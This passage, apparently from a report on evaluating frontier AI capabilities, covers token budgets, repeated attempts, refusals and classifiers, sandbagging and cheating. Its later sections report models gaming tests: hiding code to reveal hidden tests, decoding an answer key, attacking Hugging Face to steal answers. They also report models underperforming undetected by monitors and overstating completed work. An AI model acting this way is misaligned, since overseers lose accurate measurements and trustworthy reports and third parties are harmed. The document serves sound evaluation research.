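The constant a sets the overall level, and UK AISI's estimates of b lie between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

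UK AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures imply a much steeper relationship. Between a minute and an hour, the time grows 60-fold and the tokens about 1,000-fold, so b would be log 1,000 / log 60, or about 1.7. Between an hour and a 40-hour working week, b would be log 1,000 / log 40, or about 1.9. Counting all 168 hours of the week still gives about 1.3.

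The conflict remains even on a generous reading of the rough figures. If a one-minute task takes 20,000 tokens and b is 1, an hour-long task takes 1.2 million, which fits. But a 40-hour task then takes 48 million and a 168-hour task about 200 million, both well short of billions.

The fitted value of b may be too low because it comes only from tasks that some agent solved. Long tasks that needed more tokens than the budget allowed would be missing from the data, making the curve too flat. The figure for a week may also come from a different kind of evidence. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. That is the most the model used, whereas the power law describes the fewest tokens any agent needed.

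UK AISI has yet to publish the detailed analysis, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. It affects how evaluators would test a week-long task, since 48 million tokens would fit within UK AISI's usual limit of 50 million, but a task that takes billions would need a completely different test.

Individual tasks can also fall far from the trend. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest takes a person 12 hours and would require 18 million tokens at the rate of tokens per human hour seen in The Last Ones. The relationship helps predict which parts of a benchmark a token cap will affect, but it can't show that a particular task is impossible within a given budget.

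### Time horizons at different budgets

If a token cap removes the longest tasks, it also shortens the time horizon. UK AISI estimated 80% horizons for its hacking tasks at several budgets. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The token budget also affected how fast models appeared to improve. Among models released over the past year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. UK AISI had previously estimated, with the smaller budget, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about 6-fold growth a year. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold a year. This calculation shows only how large the effect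 could be, because the 60% figure and the 4.7-month estimate cover different periods.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of UK AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes an earlier warning from UK AISI that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". UK AISI's newer estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that discourages extreme values. This method can produce an estimate when an agent has few failures, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty's strength. The two-hour figure is also uncertain, because even at the smaller budget, the best models' near-perfect results on the longest tasks gave their horizons very wide upper error bars. The evidence that horizons grow with the budget is much stronger than the evidence for either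 figure.

### Repeated attempts

An evaluator, or an attacker, can also spend extra tokens on starting again. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and a 65% chance in 10. The agent needs 29 attempts to reach 95%.

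The expected cost per success is

cost per attempt / p

An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts needs ten attempts on average for each success. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a success would cost about $100. Such an agent looks weak on a benchmark, but $100 for a working attack would be cheap for many criminals. OpenAI recommends reporting the cost per success for this reason.

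Both formulas assume that p is the same on every task, which is rarely true. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, ten attempts per task raise its score from 10% to 65%. If it instead always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, its score stays at 10% however often it tries.

Real benchmarks usually fall in between. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the files on its first attempt. If every file had been equally hard, four attempts would have raised that to 96%, but Sol reached only 68.7%, because trying again didn't help with most of the files it had failed the first time. Anthropic found a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench-Science, where a given model's success rate is either at least 80% or at most 20% on about two-thirds of the tasks. An average cost per success can therefore be badly misleading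 for an attacker who needs to break into one particular system, because the agent may have no chance against it.

The same unevenness determines whether one long run is better than many short ones. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. For the price of one long run, an attacker could make 25 short ones. If every task had a 5% chance of success in a short run, 25 short runs would have a 72% chance of at least one success, well above 30%. But if the 5% came from a few easy tasks and the rest needed more than 2 million tokens, short runs would never solve the rest.

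McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total token budget into one, two, five or ten attempts. With their full budget for Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts solved 61% of the questions and one long attempt solved 42%. The difference was 6 points on Terminal-Bench and about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Pro, ten attempts overtook one only when the total budget reached between 23 and 30 million tokens, because an agent has to get a certain distance into a task before it has any chance of finishing. But the three newest models did better on FrontierMath with a single long attempt. Restarting seems to help models less as they get better at recovering from mistakes.

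A pass@k score also reflects practical capability only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. An attacker can usually tell when an exploit has worked, and a program's tests can identify a good fix, but a patient with ten different diagnoses may not know which is right. McFadyen and colleagues' rule of counting any correct answer has the same limitation. Models working on HealthBench without feedback often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so scoring only their last answer lowered the results, whereas models that found a correct fix on SWE-bench Pro kept it.

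Irregular accounts for both the length and number of runs by calculating the cost per success at a range of budgets. With a very small budget, the agent hardly ever succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI suggests looking for the point where this cost is lowest when choosing a budget.

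The token budget with the lowest cost per success shows how cheaply an attacker could succeed, but it can be well below the budget needed to show what the model can do. Suppose 5 million tokens cost $1 and give a 5% success rate, and each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points. If every run uses its whole budget, the average cost per success is $20 at 5 million tokens, $20 at 10 million, $27 at 20 million and $40 at 40 million. The cost per success is lowest between 5 and 10 million tokens, but the agent succeeds at least twice as often at 40 million. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should keep raising the budget past the lowest-cost point until the success rate stops rising.

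### Whether a very large budget measures the right thing

Giving an agent a billion tokens or a thousand attempts may show what is possible with a lot of money rather than what a likely user would do. OpenAI warns that too large a budget in a test of safeguards can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is. McFadyen and colleagues think low-budget results are informative about people with few resources, and high-budget results about well-funded ones.

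This objection is weak for most of the hacking results because the amounts are small. None of UK AISI's runs cost more than $60. Irregular's runs cost up to $20 for most of its hard challenges and close to $100 for a few. An ordinary criminal could afford these sums. Testing is expensive for evaluators because they must repeat such runs across many tasks and models, while an attacker may need only one success.

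The objection is stronger for tasks that need billions of tokens. UK AISI replies that token prices keep falling, so a capability that is too expensive for most people today may not stay that way. Newer models can also need fewer tokens. Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, a successful attack with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol. Cursor, which makes programming software, found that Claude Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% on its coding benchmark for $3.53 per task, while Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% for $5.69.

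However, these savings come from new models, and a developer can test each one and add new safeguards before release. It can also restrict an older model if cheaper tokens make that model more dangerous. The argument from falling costs is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights will benefit from cheaper hardware for years. A developer deciding whether to release weights should therefore test with budgets well above what most users can afford now. For other models, a curve with the cost marked at each point lets readers choose the budget that fits the attacker they are worried about.

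### The budgets that system cards disclose

Such curves are still uncommon. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 publications that report results on their benchmarks, including system cards, launch posts, papers and leaderboards. They found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 56% didn't give the number of attempts per task. When the token budget is missing, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

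Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discloses many limits, but often in turns or hours rather than tokens. On ExploitBench, the model had 300 turns and five attempts at each flaw. Prompts to keep trying, like those Anthropic used with Opus 5, raised the model's average from 11.80 to 12.61 capability flags. On ExploitGym, Anthropic reports results with both two-hour and six-hour limits, so readers can see how extra time changes them. However, a model on faster hardware can do more within the same time limit. For some coding tests, the card also shows the average cost per task at each level of reasoning effort.

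In its tests of Astra on ExploitGym, OpenAI capped the number of tokens, with no time limit, and plotted the success rate against the tokens the model wrote. This is close to what UK AISI recommends, but the card's description of the test does not state the cap. For SRE-Bench, OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for four, and adds up the tokens from all four.

Two evaluators who both report a number of tokens may be counting different things. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes. An agent rereads its history on every turn, so after 100 calls with 100,000 tokens of history each, it has already used 10 million tokens by their count, but it may have written only a small fraction of them.

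Developers can also use different numbers of attempts to score the same benchmark. On ExploitBench, OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic runs five and pools three of them, chosen at random. OpenAI's method therefore gives the same agent a higher score on average.

OpenAI lists longer runs among the changes that might reveal more capability than its tests of Astra did. Its browser test supports this, since Astra needed more than a day to succeed. OpenAI gives the hours and the maximum number of subagents for that test, but not the tokens or the cost, so readers can't work out what it would cost an attacker to do the same.

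## Refusals, safeguards and deliberate underperformance

An agent with enough skill, a good scaffold and a large budget can still fail a task because it never properly attempts it. The model may refuse, an external safeguard may interrupt it, or the model may deliberately underperform. These problems matter most in tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers train their models to refuse that kind of request.

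### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI corrects for refusals in the four biology tests that it uses for its High threshold. It identifies the questions that the model refused or answered too cautiously to be complete, and counts them all as correct. This gives a conservative upper figure, because the model could not have done better by answering. The results for GPT-6 Astra were:

| Test | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Level of concern |
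|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The correction moved Astra across the level of concern only on the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually pick up in the laboratory or from colleagues. The test is not agentic, since the model only chooses one of four answers to each question.

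Astra's raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers and its adjusted score to 54, so it declined to fully answer about 16 questions. It would have needed to get ten of them right to reach 80%. Guessing would have added about four correct answers, for a total of 70%. If Astra had done as well on the 16 as on the 44 questions it answered, it would have scored about 86%. It therefore probably knows enough to pass 80%, but its adjusted score of 90% is an upper limit on what it knows rather than an estimate.

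SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, scores the model only on the questions it doesn't refuse. On the tacit-knowledge test, that method would give the same 86%. The method assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the others, which may be wrong if the model refuses the most specialised ones.

OpenAI's method doesn't require that assumption, but it raises the score of any model that refuses more, so a model that refused every question would get 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. Adjusted scores are useful for deciding whether to take precautions with one model, but they can mislead when comparing two.

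### Refusals in a long run

An agent might refuse at step 40 of a 60-step task. Counting that run as a success would credit the agent with steps it never tried. Excluding the run can bias the success rate downward, because an agent that reaches the dangerous part of a task is usually doing well.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a hacking task and reaches the point of writing an exploit in 60 of them. It refuses in 20 of those 60, tries in the other 40, and succeeds in 30. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 37.5% if the evaluator excludes them, and 50% if they count as successes. If the 20 refused attempts would have gone as well as the other 40, the agent's success rate without refusals would be 45%.

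Refusals can also be hard to find in a long transcript. An agent may skip one step without saying so and fail later for what looks like an ordinary reason. An automatic grader can record even an open refusal as a wrong answer, as with the model that submitted apologies in UK AISI's hacking exercises.

The evaluator has to get the agent past a refusal to learn what it would have done otherwise. METR's researchers edited refusals by hand in their 2023 phishing exercise, but this would be slow in a benchmark with thousands of runs.

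### Safeguards that interrupt the model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, programs that detect risky subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier triggered during Anthropic's capability tests, an older model, Opus 4.8, took over for the rest of the run.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable's runs, and Opus 4.8 took over. The loss was small because Opus is nearly as good at these tasks, scoring 82.7% by itself. But if Opus had done as well as usual on those runs, Fable would have lost only about 1 point instead of 3.7. Opus may be weaker on the tasks that trigger the classifiers, or at continuing another model's unfinished work. Chance could also explain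 some of the difference.

The loss would have been much larger without a replacement model. If the classifiers had ended the interrupted runs, and Fable had matched Mythos's success rate on the others, Fable would have scored about 70%. Some outside evaluators could get similarly reduced scores, because Anthropic's standard API blocks a flagged request by default and leaves the developer to arrange a fallback.

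How much safeguards lower a score depends on the skill being tested. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, and both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use test. But on ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, and did not publish cyber scores for it. Opus 4.8 scored 40% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78%, so a test of the public product would have produced about half the underlying model's score.

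The classifiers also affect legitimate work. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic reports no separate score for Fable 5 because this task counts as a blocked cyber activity, but Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many sessions it had.

A block or a switch to another model leaves a record, so an evaluator can count the affected runs. One of Fable 5's original safeguards, meant to hinder the development of rival frontier models, instead altered Claude's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Within days of the launch, Anthropic replaced it with one that hands the request to an Opus model. If a developer used a safeguard like the original without telling outside testers, the testers could easily mistake its effects for a lack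 of skill.

### Helpful-only models

Developers turn the classifiers off to measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. If the model itself would still refuse, they often test a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess how a refused run would have ended. But the helpful-only model is not the one the developer releases. It may come from an earlier point in training and may be less polished.

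Anthropic asked experts to judge how much an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons. The experts found that the model made overoptimistic plans, got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and rarely had new ideas. Anthropic found some of these weaknesses in the released model too, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

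This is a serious problem for Anthropic's risk assessment. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, partly because the model had few original ideas and poor technical judgment. If the helpful-only version exaggerated those faults, some of that evidence came from a weakness in the test.

Biology experts who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no better than Mythos 5, and sometimes worse, although Mythos 5.1 does better on most benchmarks. A poor helpful-only version could explain this, but the group was small and the earlier exercise had generally used a helpful-only version too, so the ratings don't show how much that version affected the results. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final Mythos 5.1, so its conclusion is not based entirely on the experts' exercise.

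Testing both versions on the same tasks would help settle the question. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with the final model, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar. OpenAI made this comparison for Astra on several biology tests and reported the better score. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the released version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of predicting how well certain viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.42.

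Reporting the better score makes sense for ruling out a capability, since neither version was consistently stronger. Both scores were well below OpenAI's levels of concern, which were 0.60 for the protein test and 0.75 for the virus test. But the better score can still understate capability if the released model refuses part of a task and the helpful-only model does it badly.

### Looking for sandbagging

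Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Anthropic is concerned that a model might recognise a pre-release test and hide a dangerous ability to avoid the extra scrutiny or safeguards that a high score would bring. A helpful-only model could do this too, because training a model not to refuse doesn't guarantee it will try its best.

Anthropic checked 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests of the helpful-only version, and the rest from cyber and AI-research tests. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort. It also rated how unusual or worrying each transcript was overall. A researcher then examined the nine transcripts that scored above a set level on either scale.

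In six of the nine, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a proper attempt. In two others, it wrote that it should not try too hard at part of a biology task that could help someone cause harm. In the ninth, it decided against a trick that would have made its program look faster than it was. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final version of Mythos 5.

The two biology transcripts are awkward for Anthropic because it had trained this version of the model not to hold back. Anthropic acknowledges that they add some uncertainty but thinks they are unlikely to affect its conclusions significantly. The model's work was not clearly worse than usual, and it generally pointed out the limitations of its answers. Some of Anthropic's most important biology evidence also came from harmless tasks, such as protecting crops from disease, which gave the model little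 reason to hold back.

A more basic limitation is that none of the tests Anthropic checked was critical to its decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the review provides only indirect evidence about the tests that were.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked 800 transcripts and found none with a sandbagging score above 1 out of 10. In one transcript, the helpful-only version wrote a tool call in the wrong format and then produced gibberish. Anthropic did not think this was deliberate, but it is an example of a helpful-only model failing at something the evaluator did not mean to test.

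Both reviews would be most likely to catch a model that wrote down its intention to hold back or made obvious mistakes. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors reliably detecting it. This makes transcripts with no signs of sandbagging much weaker evidence that a very capable model was trying its best, though it does not show that Astra would sandbag without instructions or that Anthropic's models could hide it equally well.

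### When a model knows it is in a test

A model would need to tell tests apart from real use to underperform only in tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for signs of this evaluation awareness in Astra's written reasoning. In OpenAI's published results, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's maximum effort.

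Apollo had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often recognised the tests. The percentages measure how often the models recognised they were being tested, so they don't show that either model scored below its ability.

More realistic tasks seem to reduce the problem. When OpenAI had Astra continue earlier coding tasks from its own employees, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But evaluation awareness doesn't always appear in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 during a long simulated conversation about emotional support, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool's output suggested that the model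 was treating the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading.

Evaluation awareness is often unsurprising in a capability test. An agent that has to recover a secret string from a container, for example, has good reason to think it is being tested. Awareness can even raise a score. In one biology transcript that Anthropic reviewed, the helpful-only Mythos 5 justified helping partly on the grounds that it believed it was in an evaluation.

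Awareness of being tested can also lower a model's score even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. When OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, much of the model's reasoning about the test was about whether the task was deliberately impossible. An agent that decides a task is impossible may stop trying, even if it could have solved it.

An evaluator could check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its score by changing what the model believes and rerunning the test. Anthropic has done this in tests of behaviour. It tried three ways of suppressing patterns in Mythos 5's internal activity that were linked to evaluation awareness. One clearly increased unprompted deception, while the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

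If the same change raised a model's score on a hacking test, that would be evidence that the model had been holding back. An unchanged score would be harder to interpret, because the change might not have fully removed the model's awareness or might have damaged its reasoning. Evaluators could also fine-tune the model on good solutions, which recovered most of the hidden skill in password-locked models. Neither method requires the model to write honestly about how hard it is trying.

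## Ways in which scores overstate capability

An agent can also score higher than its ability justifies. It may cheat, remember the answer, or have practised on such similar tasks that its score is a poor guide to other work. The grader may accept work it should reject. These errors don't simply cancel out the ones that lower scores, because a single run can be misleading in both directions. If an agent breaks into the grader's files and copies the answer, its score overstates its ability to do the task and leaves out the skill it showed in breaking in.

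### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did both. In one task, it used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to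 reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's standard method is to count cheating runs as failures. For Sol, it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
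| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change an agent's estimated time horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a β of 1 in METR's formula, these rates imply time horizons of about 4.4, 8 and 14.4 hours.

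A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. Excluding such runs avoids assuming the model would have failed, but in Sol's case it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the most useful to someone who needs the work done properly, because cheating doesn't complete a real job.

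Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports results from a 2025 METR experiment. Models hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The survey also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which some models that did not hack ordinary tasks hacked harder versions of them. Hacking on harder tasks is a particular problem for time horizons, which depend heavily on the hardest tasks a model can complete.

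Evaluators can block some of the shortcuts that inflate scores by restricting what the agent can do. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on an offline version of ExploitGym that does not let the agent install new software during a run. These restrictions also remove tools that a real attacker would have, so they may cause the score to understate capability somewhat.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. Rogero reports that the models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests. Any answers they stole would have inflated their benchmark scores. But a successful attack on a real company is better evidence of dangerous hacking ability than a correct answer in a practice exercise.

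### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a test's tasks or answers, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data or are available online during the test. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is an example. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw catalogued in 2023 and the patch that fixed it. Astra could not turn that flaw into a working attack. It then recalled a different one, catalogued in 2024, and used it to run its own code.

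ExploitBench gives full marks to any attempt that runs arbitrary code, so Astra got 100% for a flaw it had failed to exploit, by using an older one it remembered. ExploitGym would have given it no credit, because its judge checks that the agent used the intended flaw. The ExploitBench score therefore overstates how well Astra can develop an attack from a bug it hasn't seen before. Remembering old flaws is still useful for attacking outdated software, but not software with the latest patches.

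Memory can't explain all of Astra's lead over Sol, because the lead persisted on OpenAI's newer version of the benchmark, built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Memory's contribution to the original 100% is harder to estimate. A lower code-execution rate on the new flaws could mean that Astra could no longer rely on memory, or that the new flaws were harder. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could test a capable model whose training data ends before either set of flaws became public. If that model also did worse on the new set, the new flaws are probably harder.

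An agent with web access can look up answers that it never saw in training. Rogero describes a review by Cursor, a programming-software company, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model that conducted the review judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from retrieving a known solution. If an agent passed 70% of a benchmark's tasks but retrieved the solutions to 63% of the tasks it passed, it would have solved only 26% of the benchmark itself. The 70% score would overstate what the agent had demonstrated, though 26% would be a lower bound on its ability because it might have solved some of the retrieved tasks without looking them up.

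Anthropic found a more elaborate case in BrowseComp, a test of web research. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark, then searched for the answer key. It found and decoded the key in two runs and failed in 16 others.

Contamination is a greater risk for public competition problems than for private tasks, such as the unpublished programs in SRE-Bench. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's 30.9-minute time horizon in competition mathematics.

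### Training on similar tasks

Training a model on tasks like those in a test can inflate its score, even if the model doesn't cheat and hasn't seen the answers. METR raised this possibility when it tested Mythos 5.1 on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. In comments included in Anthropic's system card, METR called the result particularly impressive but thought it plausible that the models' training had been specifically optimised for similar tasks.

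If so, Mythos 5.1 really is good at speedruns, and anyone who needs a small model trained quickly will benefit. But METR uses the speedrun as a sign of how well a model can do AI research in general. Most people who are good at speedruns have probably learned a great deal about machine learning, so their results are evidence of wider ability. A model that has practised thousands of similar exercises may have learned much less that it can use elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on two tests that needed more judgement, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual reasoning. Narrow practice would produce this result, but those tests could also be harder for models in other ways.

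Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's can inflate scores, and this is difficult to avoid because a good automatic test is also good training material. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) points out that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for. Harbor, a leading platform for running agentic evaluations, is also a platform for reinforcement learning. Keeping the test questions secret prevents models from memorising them but doesn't stop developers from training on very similar ones.

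A small test is especially easy to distort by training on similar tasks. The forum essay *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original set had only 14 tasks that would take a person between one and four hours. The best models' time horizons were in this range for much of 2025. A developer that happened to train on tasks resembling a few of these could have raised its model's horizon considerably without improving it much at other work. METR has since moved to a larger set, which should reduce the effect of any one task.

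### Broken tasks and graders

Broken tests often make scores too low, as when a task is impossible or a grader expects something the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI corrected an error of this kind in SEC-bench Pro. The public grader runs an agent's input on the vulnerable version of the JavaScript engine, a version with that flaw patched, and the latest version. It also has to establish that the problem comes from particular source files, and scores were capped because it could not do this reliably.

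The agent that OpenAI added reads the first agent's work and checks whether repairing those files stops the input from working. This is a sensible test of cause and effect, but it relies on a model's judgement, so it could also accept bad submissions. Readers also can't fairly compare Astra's score with the one in Sol's original card, because Sol's came from the old grader.

Other faults can push scores up. In the protein-design test that OpenAI retired, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, and a setting name containing "single_true" revealed this. A model guessing at random among all 32 possible sets of candidates would be right about 3% of the time, but one that knew there was a single correct protein would be right 20% of the time, two-thirds of the way to the 30% that OpenAI had used as its level of concern. Astra scored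 0%, so the hint did not inflate its result, but it could have made a weaker model look much more dangerous.

A grader can also measure the wrong thing even when it works as intended. In another retired test, models designed DNA sequences to bind to certain proteins, and other AI models predicted how well each design would bind. OpenAI was concerned that a capable model might learn to imitate the grading models' mistakes, which would raise its score without making its designs work any better in a laboratory. OpenAI now wants to rely more on real experiments, which are slower and more expensive.

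### Why automatic scoring favours current models

A program can grade a task only if someone has defined success precisely. Current models are also easier to train on such tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a grader too. Developers can give models plenty of practice on coding tasks with tests, but it is harder to give them practice at deciding which research question is worth asking.

Clear feedback also helps an agent during the task. An agent repairing a program can run the tests, see which ones fail and try again. METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with clear, continuous measures of success and plenty of objective feedback. In much real work, such feedback comes too late to be useful. A researcher may have to choose one experiment out of ten because there is only enough computing power for one.

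METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can check. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Code can pass its tests and still be unusable because it is badly organised or ignores something the customer obviously wanted.

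Time horizons can also overstate what an agent can do. METR bases them on how long tasks take paid, skilled people who start with no knowledge of the project, like a new employee or freelancer. If an employee who knows the code could finish a two-hour task in 30 minutes, an agent with a two-hour horizon may replace only half an hour of that employee's work. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's full day of work.

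Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1 showed weaknesses that automatic tests can miss. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of its work was complete, and ignored important instructions. It sometimes kept repeating actions that weren't working. A test of the finished code would catch some of these mistakes, but not a false statement in the report that accompanies the code.

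### Freelance projects and new research

If automatic scoring overstates what current models can do, they should do worse when people judge complete pieces of work. One way to check is the Remote Labor Index, in which people judge an agent's freelance work against a professional's. It has 240 projects worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the highest score in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. The same model scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests cover different work and set different standards. Still, anyone who used the coding scores to estimate how much professional work Fable 5 could do would have greatly overestimated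 the amount.

A benchmark can also understate the difference between two models. Opus 4.8 scored 1.6 points below Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it scored 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about half of Fable 5's score. Terminal-Bench was too easy to show how much better Fable 5 was at finishing a whole project.

The gap is closing quickly. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with a best score of 2.5% in October 2025. Some of the earlier rise came with better scaffolds, so it does not all reflect better models. The index also gives no credit for work that is almost good enough, so a modest improvement in quality could make many projects pass at once. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that current models are good only at tasks with automatic graders. Claims about the limits of agents based on the 2.5% result would already be badly out of date, although Fable 5.2 still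 failed to match the professional on most projects.

Inventing something new may be harder for models than carrying out a client's brief. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a research task in which they could make repeated improvements and see how well each one worked. In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on existing proposals. It then tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without internet access. Even with clear feedback, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined ingredients similar to those in published research.

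This experiment suggests that success at improving a known method step by step is weak evidence of an ability to invent a new one. It doesn't show that models can't do original research. It covered only one kind of task, and most human researchers also spend much of their time recombining known ideas. The models tested are no longer the newest, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since crossed OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

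### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate and understate capability at the same time. An agent may pass because it was trained on similar tasks, even though it would struggle with messier real-world versions of them. Another agent may have the skill but fail because a website limits how often it can load a page or shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Both errors arise because a benchmark needs hundreds of tasks that evaluators can specify exactly, run cheaply and grade automatically.

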